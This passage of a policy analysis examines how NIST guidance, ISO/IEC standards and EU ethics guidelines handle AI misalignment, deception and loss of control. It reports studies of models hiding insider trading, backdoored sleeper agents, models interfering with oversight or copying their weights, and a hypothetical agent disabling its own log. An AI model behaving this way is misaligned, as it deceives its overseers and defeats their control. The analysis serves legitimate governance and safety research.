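- They should use interpretability methods, which examine how a model reaches its outputs, to "verify alignment with intended purpose". This is the closest thing to a check for misalignment, and NIST links it to information integrity and bias.
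- They should have a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, and criteria for deactivating systems.
- "Autonomous agents" appear without explanation in a list of security concerns, between reverse engineering and model theft.
- The word "misalignment" survives once, in the phrase "misalignment between systems and users". NIST's remedy there is an acceptable use policy.

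An acceptable use policy sets rules for people's behavior. It can help when staff use a system for something it was never meant to do, but it has no effect on what the system learned in training.

NIST also asks organisations to evaluate "risk-relevant capabilities", but includes no matching action for propensities. Before NIST wrote the draft, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had told it that evaluations cover capabilities, propensities such as a tendency to seek power, and alignment with human intentions.

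### The exclusion of "speculative risks"

NIST explained the limits of its list by saying that the profile focuses on risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing. It left out, for example, "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". It said future updates may add further risks.

This reason is general, and NIST never connects it to the deleted wording. It may even be a response to GovAI. Murray and colleagues had asked NIST to define the scope of the list, which suggests that the draft had not done so clearly. One option they proposed was to limit the list to risks that could have an impact within 12 or 24 months. NIST instead chose a limit based on evidence.

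The reason fits some concepts better than others. Misspecification was not speculative in mid-2024. MIRI cited published research on sycophancy in leading language models that people were already using, and experiments on goal misgeneralisation, including the coin experiment. NIST had no good reason to doubt that sycophancy existed, though it could fairly have questioned how much harm sycophancy did.

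The evidence on deception was thinner and came from laboratories. In the study by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio under pressure to perform, traded on an inside tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Hubinger and colleagues, whom GovAI also cited, deliberately trained models to behave harmfully in response to a trigger and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Both experiments showed that such behaviour was possible, but not how often a company should expect it from an ordinary product.

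It was fair to call loss of control "speculative". Most of the works GovAI listed were arguments about future systems. The interim international report recorded broad agreement that general-purpose AI at the time lacked the capabilities to pose the risk, and MIRI conceded much the same about serious harm from misalignment. MIRI also grouped misspecification with power-seeking and long-term planning, which may have made it easier to defer the whole category.

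### Why chemical and biological misuse stayed in

NIST did not apply its rule evenly. The first risk in the profile is that AI could make it easier to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. NIST's description of this risk begins "In the future" and cites research in which language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to people planning a biological attack. NIST acknowledges that some of the capabilities it describes are beyond existing tools, and recommends monitoring them. Someone sceptical about loss of control might have treated that risk in almost the same way.

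NIST has three possible defences. First, an evidence base can include studies that found little danger, and researchers had at least measured this risk with human participants. Second, NIST thought specialised biological and chemical design tools might add more to the risk than chatbots do. Third, the harm would be enormous. A participant in the online discussion *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents* still thought NIST had been too relaxed about CBRN weapons, because the reassuring results applied only to models that developers keep on their own servers.

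However, severity cannot distinguish the two risks, because people who worry about loss of control expect it to be at least as harmful. In the profile, NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences, but it does not account for severity in its rule about evidence.

A likelier explanation is that the White House had asked for CBRN to be covered. Executive Order 14110 has a subsection on reducing CBRN threats. Yet the same order lists three dangers in its definition of a dual-use foundation model: help with CBRN weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". NIST's list has entries for weapons and cyberattacks but none for evading human control. The profile quotes the definition in a footnote but stops before the three dangers.

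### The case for NIST's caution

The profile is for any organisation that uses generative AI, and most of these will never train a model. A hospital that buys a transcription tool can check the transcripts for errors and teach its staff not to trust them blindly, but it cannot inspect the objective that the developer trained the model on. Commenters were already telling NIST that the draft had too many actions and did not distinguish clearly between developers and everyone else. A Misalignment category would have made both problems worse unless NIST had written a separate set of actions for developers.

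It was also unclear what those actions would be. NIST calls the science of AI measurement and safety "generally immature", and in 2024 nobody had a reliable test for whether a model would deceive its developer. A voluntary document's influence depends on its credibility, and organisations may take the rest of it less seriously if it includes suggestions they cannot carry out.

The parent framework still applies when the profile leaves out a risk. NIST states that the framework's actions apply to generative AI, and these include mechanisms to deactivate systems that depart from their intended use. NIST also promised to revise the profile as evidence of further risks appeared.

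### The case against it

This defence is weaker for misspecification and deception than for a risk that nobody had yet proposed. Both were in NIST's own draft, so the agency's staff had at one point thought them suitable for the same readers. NIST could have kept a short phrase about goals without writing any new actions, or moved the phrase to the introduction, which discusses other risks that are not on the list.

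Requiring evidence before listing a risk can also keep companies from collecting that evidence, because they look for the problems named in guidance and record them under its headings. If a model misleads a tester and the company records the episode as confabulation, the record adds nothing to what is known about deception. MIRI had warned NIST not to assume that a risk is small because it is hard to measure. NIST itself asks organisations to track risks that they cannot measure quantitatively, which is hard to reconcile with leaving risks off its list for lack of evidence.

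The demand reappears in an action on whistleblowers, in which NIST wants organisations to protect people who report a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. An engineer who suspects that a model behaves differently under test may have only a few odd transcripts, and substantiating the suspicion could require the kind of investigation that the report was meant to start.

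The drafters of the EU code of practice faced similarly incomplete evidence and made the opposite choice on loss of control.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

NIST never specified how much evidence would be enough, but its treatment of other risks gives some idea. For CBRN weapons, it accepted studies with mostly reassuring results. It wrote that security researchers had "already demonstrated" prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and evidently considered this enough, at least for a security risk.

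Misspecification now passes this test easily. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had become excessively flattering and agreed with users who were making harmful decisions. OpenAI traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The company wanted the model to be helpful, but its training partly rewarded pleasing users instead. This happened in a product with hundreds of millions of users, so nobody could attribute it to an artificial laboratory scenario.

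Deception also qualifies if demonstrations count as evidence. In the "at all costs" experiments from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, later models interfered with oversight more directly than GPT-4 did in the study by Scheurer and colleagues. The researchers had pushed the models so hard towards a goal that the results still provide little evidence of how common such behaviour is in ordinary use, but NIST did not require such evidence for prompt injection.

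Loss of control is a harder case. Uuk and colleagues found only limited support for it in systems available up to mid-2025. Proof that people had permanently lost control of a system would arrive too late for NIST or anyone else to use. A more reasonable test is evidence of the components, such as a model copying its own weights or interfering with its supervision, and researchers have observed both in experiments. That evidence would justify doing what NIST did for CBRN weapons in 2024, when it named the risk, reported the evidence on both sides and recommended monitoring. It would not justify telling every organisation to prepare for a takeover.

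NIST has itself moved some way in this direction. In March 2026 it received over 80 substantive comments on its request for information about the security of AI agents. According to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), the request covered the potential for "even uncompromised models" to undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems through specification gaming or misaligned objectives. An uncompromised model is one that no attacker has tampered with, so the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. The request made no finding about these risks, and it concerned agents, which act more independently than the chatbots of 2024. But NIST was asking how to secure systems that companies were already deploying, and in 2024 it had set aside only the speculative risks of future ones.

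## NIST guidance on misuse and on AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition listed three such risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". CNAS (2023), a security think tank, describes all three as potential national security risks in its annotated copy of the order.

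The control-evasion clause links deception to loss of control but doesn't specify who evades control. "Human control" suggests the model does, since a person hiding from the authorities would not normally be described as evading human control, but the clause could also refer to a person who uses a model to evade oversight. The clause also concerns only capability, so a model meets the definition if it performs well at such tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, even if it has no tendency to attempt them.

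The order also directed the Commerce Department to produce guidelines on the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of these models. The US AI Safety Institute, a new unit within NIST, addressed misuse first.

### The clause in the misuse guidelines

The institute's first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024), covered only the risk that people will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. It quoted the order's definition in a footnote and repeated it in the glossary, so the guidelines applied to models that could evade human control. But the introduction's list of ways to misuse a model shortened the definition's clause on this to "aid deception and obfuscation", which left out human control and covered only a model helping a dishonest person. The known misuse risks that NIST told developers to consider were weapons, cyberattacks and sexual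 abuse imagery, and did not include aiding deception.

NIST published the revised draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. The definition appears in the same two places, but NIST replaced "aid deception and obfuscation" with "generate harmful or dangerous content" in the introduction's list.

| Text | Treatment of the control-evasion clause | Outcome |
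|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | One of three example risks in a definition | Starting point |
| Misuse draft, July 2024 | Full wording in a footnote and the glossary, and a shorter version about misuse in the introduction | Narrowed |
| Misuse draft, January 2025 | Full wording in a footnote and the glossary only | Dropped from the list of risks |
| Request on AI agents, January 2026 | Absent, though NIST names specification gaming and misaligned objectives | Dropped, with a related concept added |

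The draft does not explain the deletion. The phrase was vague enough to cover almost any lie told using a computer, which would be reason enough to cut it. Some reference to deception by people remains in the January draft, which mentions "AI-enabled fraud" in a table of mitigations.

The guidelines still leave an odd gap. A model whose only dangerous ability was evading oversight would count as a dual-use foundation model, but none of the practices would deal with that ability unless a malicious person meant to exploit it.

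### Why methods for misuse do not fit a model acting on its own

A company's coding agent might turn off its own activity log, without being asked, because logging slows the work down. A developer who followed the January 2025 draft step by step would have had trouble with such a case at almost every stage.

The developer would begin with a "threat profile", which identifies a threat actor, the tasks that actor must complete, the model capabilities that would help, and the resulting harm. To estimate the risk, the developer would then consider how many malicious people exist, what motivates them and how much the model adds to the tools they already have. The case of the agent and its log has no threat actor, so none of these questions has a sensible answer.

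NIST recommends red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards. If they fail, the developer learns something about how the agent handles attacks but very little about how it behaves in ordinary use. The safeguards are also aimed at misuse. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, and monitoring after release lets the developer find users who abuse the system and restrict their access. Neither addresses a case like this one, in which the user made no harmful request and did not abuse the system.

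Testing capabilities, releasing a model in stages and guarding its weights make sense whether a person or an AI system causes the harm. NIST also describes tests in which an AI system completes a task fully autonomously, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in software. However, it adds that most misuse involves an instruction or other help from a malicious actor. A developer could therefore discover that a model can break into a server by itself and record the result only as a misuse risk.

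The executive order did not require NIST to cover only misuse, since its instruction included safety and trustworthiness as well as security. But there are good reasons to write about misuse separately. A human attacker gives testers something definite to imitate, and guidance on one kind of risk can be far more detailed than guidance on all of them.

NIST also told developers to manage other risks, and referred them to its main framework and the generative AI profile. This gave developers little help with control evasion, because NIST had excluded "speculative risks" of future systems from the profile. In the misuse drafts, however, NIST did cover future harms that a person intended, including the possibility that a model might one day help somebody develop a biological weapon.

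### Comments on the scope

MIRI (2024) accepted that the guidance was limited to misuse and asked for later guidance on "accident and misalignment risks". It pointed out that misuse can also make accidents more likely, because malicious people may run powerful models without precautions or use them to speed up unsafe AI development. MIRI also worried that developers would use weak arguments to claim that they had met their own risk thresholds. It expected such arguments to be even less valid for misaligned systems than for misuse, and did not want them to become standard practice.

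The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) asked NIST either to cover accidental misuse or to make clear in the title and text that the document dealt only with deliberate misuse and write another one on accidents. NIST kept the title, but in January it moved the exclusion of accidental harms from an endnote in the July draft to a footnote on the page about scope. In an appendix on chemical and biological risks, it also suggested considering "unintentional harm" from researchers who lack safety expertise. Both changes fit the request, but they concern careless people. A system that pursues the wrong objective is hard to classify as either misuse or accident, because its behaviour may be purposeful even though no person intended the harm.

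Others wanted a broader list of misuses. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) argued that people can deliberately use models to discriminate or to spread convincing falsehoods. It counted "deception and obfuscation" among the forms of intentional misuse in the draft, so NIST's shortening of the phrase had evidently obscured its connection with human control for at least one reader.

Commenters whose requests fitted the existing scope did better. Abbate and Lekas, writing for SIIA, suggested a marginal-risk approach, which counts only the danger a model adds to what people can already do. They also asked NIST to cover companies beyond the original developer. Both ideas are in the January draft. The AI Alliance reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In GovAI's response, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues also asked NIST to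 consider other companies in the supply chain. Because several organisations made similar requests, it is impossible to tell which letters influenced the draft.

Writing for GovAI, Schuett and colleagues also asked NIST to explain how monitoring should account for AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little or no explicit instruction. The January draft's recommendations on monitoring do not mention such systems.

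On stopping, NIST moved away from what MIRI had asked for. MIRI wanted firm "red lines" at which a company would halt development or limit deployment, and a procedure for quickly withdrawing a model that turned out to be too dangerous. Three edits in the January draft weakened the existing language:

- A risky deployment could be "modified, delayed, or canceled" in July, but only modified or delayed in January.
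- As a last resort, the July draft included the option to "not develop the model at all". In January, the furthest step was to delay development.
- NIST removed "restricting access to the model" from its examples of how to respond to new kinds of misuse.

NIST's table of mitigations still includes discontinuing a model. The edits matter for loss of control because, until a developer understands the cause of alarming behaviour, it has few remedies other than withdrawing the model.

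The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) made the clearest request in the second round to go beyond human misuse. NIST's advice on insider threats concerned people, such as a malicious employee, and the institute proposed that an AI model could also be an insider threat. It described agents with legitimate access that might "eventually deviate from their intended scope" and even collude with one another to get around controls. The institute acknowledged that this was "an emerging, and as yet underdeveloped, area of research". Its proposal required few new controls, though, because companies already limit what a single employee can do and require two people to approve sensitive actions. They can apply both measures to an agent without first determining its goals.

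### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. NIST had released its revised misuse draft five days earlier. The draft rested on the National AI Initiative Act and a national security memorandum of October 2024 as well as the order, and NIST accepted comments on it until 15 March. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A year after the revised draft appeared, NIST was still citing it as a second public draft.

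NIST had narrowed the control-evasion clause by July 2024 and cut the remainder from its list of misuses before Biden left office, so the dates do not support blaming the change of government for the clause's loss. The revocation did remove the definition's official basis.

The nearest replacement is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026 and which created a category of "covered frontier models". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the National Security Agency decides which systems qualify, and developers submit them voluntarily for examination. The Congressional Research Service says the order treats advanced systems as potential dual-use tools. That description fits misuse better than it fits a system that acts against its operators.

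### The 2026 request on agent security

By then CAISI had already reintroduced misalignment in a security document, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January. The request defines agent systems as generative models with software tools that let them plan and act in the world, and notes that companies can run them with "little to no human oversight". CAISI cited existing statutes on AI research and best practice as its legal authority, so it did not need the revoked order.

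The request lists three sources of new risk: harmful data that attackers feed to a model, backdoors deliberately built into it, and uncompromised models whose own behaviour causes harm. CAISI's examples of the third are "models that exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". NIST said in its announcement that such harm can happen "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

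This reverses the misuse drafts, in which NIST excluded harm without a malicious person. In the request, CAISI included such harm and said it was not seeking feedback on people who misuse agents to carry out cyberattacks. Misspecification has therefore returned as specification gaming. Deception by the system has not returned, and the request does not name loss of control, although some of its questions relate to it.

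CAISI named misaligned objectives in the background section but did not mention them in its questions. It asked about threats in general, and its example of a control on the model itself was resistance to prompt injection. Its questions about human approval for consequential actions, limits on where an agent can act, and ways to undo what it has done were more useful for misalignment, but a respondent could answer all of these while thinking only of hackers.

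Most respondents seem to have done roughly that. Wallsten and Oh Lam drew ten main points from the comments, and none mentions specification gaming or misaligned objectives. Respondents treated indirect prompt injection as the greatest threat. Ten points can't cover every submission, but they are decent evidence of what respondents thought most urgent.

A few comments went further. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, cited research on systems that resist shutdown. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) called the security framing "dangerously incomplete" because a technically secure agent can still behave in catastrophic ways. The Box Commons has an interest in the issue because it is building a credentialing system for agent safety, but its point does not depend on that system.

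CAISI published its own account of the responses in May. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that existing cybersecurity principles need adapting. The abstract lists no individual threats, so little can be inferred from the absence of misaligned objectives. The document summarises opinions and is not a draft standard.

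### Misalignment as a security problem

Treating misalignment as a security problem lets more people act on it. A hospital that buys an agent cannot inspect its training objective, but it can decide which records the agent may open and which changes need a doctor's approval. Security engineers call this least privilege, and it was among the controls that respondents recommended most often.

These controls also work when nobody knows why an agent is misbehaving. An agent that is blocked from deleting a database cannot delete it, whether the command comes from a hacker or results from a badly chosen objective. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that several respondents wanted at least one layer of enforcement outside the model. Some cited attacks that defeated a model's own defences more than 90% of the time. Others wanted agents to have digital identities that operators can cancel at machine speed.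 NIST's 2023 framework had assumed that a system would let people switch it off. Cancelling an agent's credentials does not require its cooperation, although a capable agent might find others to use.

If the main remedy is to restrict an agent's permissions, responsibility can shift away from the company that trained the model. A business that grants too many permissions may be blamed for an objective it never chose. This could matter in court, as Wallsten and Oh Lam expect NIST's voluntary standards to become a benchmark for negligence. Documentation from developers would help, and CAISI asked what they should give to the businesses that build on their models.

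Security measurement also starts from the effects of a failure, such as leaked secrets, changed data or a stopped service. Researchers at Princeton told CAISI that agents in critical infrastructure would need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable. Such a figure doesn't separate random errors from failures caused by a consistent tendency, so an agent that works perfectly except when someone is about to replace it could score very well.

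Anthropic and Microsoft both told CAISI that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The coding agent that disabled its log had not broken into any system and used only the permissions its owner had granted. Unless the definitions change, the company may have no category under which to report what happened, and others would then not learn from it.

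In March 2026 NIST published a separate document, AI 800-4, on monitoring deployed AI systems. Respondents to the agent request described logging standards as underdeveloped. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposed a technical design for overseeing agents as they run, intervening when needed, and reporting incidents. To catch specification gaming, such a system would have to compare an agent's actions with what its user wanted, not only with a list of permissions.

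A focus on security leaves out some harms. CAISI limited its request to agents whose actions have lasting effects outside the system and set aside ordinary chatbots. That would exclude the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, one of the best-documented cases of misspecification. Passive loss of control also fits poorly, because an organisation that gradually lets agents make all its decisions may never suffer a security breach. A model that misleads its testers is harder to classify. Its false answers arguably damage the integrity of the test results, but CAISI did not ask how to assess a system that behaves differently during an assessment.

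### Internal controls under the White House accord

The next relevant text may come from outside NIST. A voluntary accord that the White House reached with leading AI companies in September 2026 sets a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls. In ordinary corporate use, internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's records accurate and make sure its staff follow the rules. Such standards could require a named executive to approve each new model without addressing what the model does. They could also cover AI agents that work inside the company, since these hold credentials and change records much as employees do, and an auditor would then have grounds to ask whether an agent can turn off its own log.

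## ISO/IEC standards on AI terms, risk and controllability

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms that SC 42's other documents reuse. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. TR 24028 is an overview of trustworthiness. TR 5469 covers functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly, and TS 8200 covers controllability. A technical report (TR) contains no requirements, while a technical specification (TS) can contain them but has less consensus behind it than a full standard.

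ISO and IEC sell most of their drafts and final texts, so outsiders depend on previews, catalogue entries and occasional committee papers. Much of what is public about the older documents comes from ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which compares its use of the word "control" with earlier uses.

| Document | Closest wording to the three concepts | Position |
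|---|---|---|
| 22989 | Controllability, and an "autonomous" level for systems that can change their own goals | A definition and a table |
| 23894 | "Control" as an organisation's measures against risk | AI risk sources are in annexes |
| 42001 | Not clear from public material | Not clear |
| TR 24028 | Mechanisms that let an operator take over | Description, without a definition |
| TR 5469 | Reward hacking and vague goals | Main text and one note |
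| TS 8200 | Loss of control and an "out of control state" | Definitions |

Nothing in the table covers deception by an AI system. As the entry for 23894 shows, a search for the word "control" would mislead, because in risk management a "control" is a measure such as a review or an access rule. A text can therefore contain many controls without addressing loss of control. According to the catalogue entry from ISO/IEC (2024), the common AI risk sources are in the annexes of 23894.

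### Reward hacking in TR 5469

At least one term from machine-learning safety research has reached an ISO/IEC text. TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has a subclause called "Reward hacking algorithms". It describes AI that finds a way to "game" its reward function and arrives at a solution that is mathematically better but dangerous in the real world. In the committee's example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people learns to follow the people it has already found, and may miss critical events elsewhere. This is misspecification, because the designers wanted the system to watch an area but rewarded it for detections.

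The committee describes two remedies. One is to have an independent system verify the reward that the original system reports and learn to counter its tricks. The other is for developers to train the reward function beforehand, using only the desired outcome. The first remedy comes close to addressing deception, since it allows for a system falsely reporting its own success.

TR 5469 also warns that AI projects may begin with "vague specifications or vague goals", which can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety. It explains that in machine learning, the choice of training data and of the formula that scores errors replaces a written specification. Testers may therefore have no separate document that would expose a bad choice.

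TR 5469 mentions reward hacking in its main text and again in a note on testing. The main text is more prominent than an annex, but the placement makes little practical difference because a technical report imposes no requirements. The committee calls the chapter a literature review.

### Controllability and the handover of control

TS 8200 defines controllability as the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". The controller is an authorised human or another external agent. To be controllable, a system must be able to show its state to the controller well enough for control, and to accept and execute the controller's instructions.

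A driverless forklift in a warehouse shows how a handover works. The example is invented, but the terms are from TS 8200.

1. Supervising software is the controller. It monitors the forklift's speed, position and load, and how confidently its camera identifies objects.
2. The camera picks up something it cannot identify. Uncertain states count as unsafe, so the software asks a human operator to take over.
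3. The software releases the steering, brakes and lift. These are "control points", the parts of the interface where a controller can act, and releasing them is "disengagement".
4. The operator takes over the same control points and receives a confirmation. This is "engagement".
5. The operator brakes and the forklift stops in a safe state.

The transfer is complete after the fourth step, although the forklift's movement has not changed. Between the third and fourth steps, nobody controls the brakes unless the designers make the software hold them until the operator confirms. TS 8200 has clauses on this kind of uncertainty. The operator may not know how heavy the load is, and the software may be unable to detect whether the operator is paying attention. Other clauses cover the time and energy a handover takes, its side effects, such as a blocked aisle, and how to test it. An organisation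 that ran those tests would learn whether its operator could take over, which it could not learn from a general promise of human oversight.

### A system that can obey but does not

Both conditions concern what a system can do. The forklift meets them if it can report its state and carry out an instruction. The definition leaves out propensity, such as whether the forklift will do these things when stopping would reduce its reward.

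The definition of an "out of control state" has the same limitation. In that state, a system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". On a literal reading, a system is not out of control if it receives an instruction and could carry it out but ignores it. The possible causes that ISO/IEC lists are interrupted communication, "system defection" (almost certainly a slip for "defect"), limited resources and security. The list is open-ended, so it does not exclude resistance by the system, but nothing in it would lead a tester to look for resistance.

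TS 8200 mentions loss of control only in its definition of a safe state, which "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control", and does not define the term. Still, a forklift that ignored instructions would be in an unsafe state. The coding agent that turned off its own activity log, for whatever reason, would pose a problem under the first condition, because TS 8200 suggests logging as one way to observe a system's state. The specification therefore covers much of what active loss of control would look like from outside, but it treats the problem as an equipment fault. A tester looking for faults may check the handover in a few typical situations and never consider that the system might behave differently under test.

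The controller does not have to be a person, either. The committee writes that it "does not presuppose who or what is in charge". If one AI system supervised every forklift in the warehouse and no employee could follow its decisions, each forklift could meet both conditions even though people had lost control of the warehouse.

ISO/IEC 22989 has a category for systems beyond outside control. In the version of its table in TR 5469, an autonomous system can modify "its operating domain or its goals without external intervention, control or oversight". This is the highest level of automation in the table, and it is listed without a warning.

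### Comparing the drafts

TS 8200, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), has the best public drafting record of the six documents. The original ISO/IEC proposal is on the website of Britain's standards body, and a preview of a marked-up draft by ISO/IEC (2023) is also available. According to the AI Standards Hub, the project began in August 2021 and the document was published in April 2024.

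| Subject | Proposal | Draft, late 2023 | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | End-users | Users and, in one place, other persons | Users and other persons |
| Decisions without oversight | Dangerous if "wrong" | Any decision may have unwanted consequences | Same as the draft |
| Purpose of outside control | To make systems "behave as intended" | Phrase absent from the introduction | Absent there, but "behaves as expected" appears later |
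| Ease of handover | "Should be easily executable" | "Ideally" within reasonable limits | Same as the draft |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | In the definition of a safe state | Same as the draft |

Loss of control appears in both the draft and the published text. Its absence from the proposal means little, because the proposal gives only the project's scope and purpose and no definitions.

Replacing "intended" with "expected" matters more for misalignment, because users of a flattering chatbot soon learn to expect flattery even if its developer never intended it. The committee gave no public reason for the change and may have seen the words as equivalent. The free preview of the draft ends before the definition of "out of control state", so people who have not bought the draft cannot tell whether that wording changed.

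The public record for TR 5469 consists mostly of dates. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, expected publication in summer 2023, but ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) did not go to its final vote until October. The committee may have rewritten part of the text in the meantime, or the editing may have taken longer than planned.

National committees hold more information than they publish. The agenda in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Thirty Seventh Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024) lists 21 votes India cast on SC 42 business. Six were "with comments", but the agenda does not include the comments. Members get the drafts through a portal that requires a login.

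With most ISO/IEC texts, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a concept missing from the published edition was in a draft and lost a vote, or whether nobody proposed it.

### New work on generative AI

One early outline of ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, openly available on the Indian bureau's website, names all three concepts. The guidance became a project for a technical specification, TS 25568. The outline's section on human autonomy gives "accidental misalignment or mis-specification of system goals" as a reason a model might not operate as intended. It also tells organisations to avoid "uncontrollable model autonomy". One example is "deceptive reward hacking", in which a model learns to behave differently under human supervision to earn more reward. A table of risk sources repeats this concern under reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which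 people's judgements of a model's answers shape its training.

The agenda shows that SC 42's members were voting on whether to support the project until 19 September 2024. Less than two months earlier, NIST had published its final generative AI profile, which dropped a nearly identical phrase from the April draft, "misalignment or mis-specification of goals". The outline also switches from "generative AI", which it uses almost everywhere else, to NIST's abbreviation in "GAI systems" in a passage on emotional entanglement. It probably borrowed from the April draft, so wording that NIST had dropped survived for a time in a proposal to ISO.

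The outline would also give the concepts more weight than TR 5469 does, because it recommends that organisations "should" take the outline's objectives and risk sources into account. But some of its terminology is confused. It uses "specification gaming" in a heading about systems that incite or manipulate people, which is not what researchers mean by the term. The committee would have good reason to change that heading even if it wanted to keep the concept.

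ISO/IEC opened the vote on the new project on 30 October 2024 and started the committee-draft stage on 8 May 2026. The scope has not changed, but it is general enough to fit a text with or without misspecification, deception and loss of control. Because the committee draft is not public, none of the five outcomes can be assigned to these concepts yet.

SC 42 is also amending ISO/IEC 22989 to cover generative AI. The enquiry draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), was open for voting from 25 August to 17 November 2025. It describes AI alignment as an effort to keep a system's use and outcomes in line with "the values and expectations of humans and human-centric objectives", and does not mention goals that a system might acquire in training. This description is closer to MIRI's broad definition than to one based on what developers and users intend.

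The amendment adds numbered definitions for terms such as "foundation model" and "prompt", but covers alignment only in the explanatory text. Other standards can refer to that passage but cannot import it as a definition. A catalogue entry gives the amendment's publication date as March 2027. ISO/IEC registered a second amendment in October 2025, but the catalogue does not state its subject, so it is unclear whether it will cover AI agents.

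### Why older vocabulary has an advantage

TS 8200 defines 31 terms, 17 of which come from earlier standards. "Control" comes from a 2017 software engineering vocabulary, "functional safety" from a 2010 standard and "system state transition" from a 1995 standard.

The committee took its definition of "failure" from an electrotechnical vocabulary: "loss of ability to perform as required". This works well for a seized bearing, but not for an agent that ignores a stop command, which has not lost any ability, or for the camera that follows people, which does exactly what its reward function requires.

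The need for consensus among national bodies probably strengthens the effect. These bodies have already accepted the terms in published standards, so a committee can reuse those terms without debating them again. A phrase such as "deceptive reward hacking" invites objections about its meaning, its translation and whether a machine can deceive at all. A concept could therefore be left out even if no national body opposed it. This is an inference from how the process works, not a reason the committee has given.

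TR 5469 suggests that the barrier is not absolute. Mariani reports that the committee developed it in liaison with the team responsible for IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, and it still included reward hacking. It may have helped that the concept was presented with a concrete hazard and two remedies, a format safety engineers already knew.

Engineers have good reasons to prefer established terms. If two companies understand a safety term differently, each may think the other is responsible for a hazard. SC 42 already uses "control" in several senses, and in 2024 Canada proposed a group to coordinate terminology.

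Engineers can also turn the older terms into tests. For example, they can send a stop command, time the response and set a pass mark without knowing the system's goal. TR 5469 describes supervisory functions that take over when they detect a safety problem. Like limits on an agent's permissions, these functions work whatever the cause of the problem, provided that the machine cannot interfere with them.

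This argument is strongest for machines with a limited number of known states. TS 8200 recommends that every state be observable, last long enough to test and be reachable through defined operations. A forklift's designers could meet these recommendations, but it would be much harder to do so for an agent that writes its own plans. TR 5469 acknowledges that technical supervision is sometimes not feasible, for example when decisions are highly complex or a system has learned new behaviours.

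## The EU AI Act and the ethics guidelines that preceded it

The EU's first official text on AI risk came from a more mixed group than the ISO/IEC committees, which inherited most of their vocabulary from engineering. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) and asked them for ethics guidelines. The group published a draft on 18 December 2018. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), and the final guidelines came out on 8 April. When the Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, it said it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from these guidelines.

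### Long-term concerns in the group's two texts

The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* listed five "critical concerns", the last being "Potential longer-term concerns". Its examples were artificial consciousness, "artificial moral agents" that reach their own moral judgements and act on them, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. The group warned in a footnote that such an AGI "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived the self-improvement. In this scenario, the misalignment doesn't come from misspecification, because the designers choose the right goals and the system later drifts away from them.

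The group wrote that these scenarios might be very unlikely and, in some cases, very harmful, and it recommended investing in research to reduce the uncertainty. In a warning above the passage, it said that the subject had been "highly controversial" and that members had not agreed on how far it was a concern, if at all.

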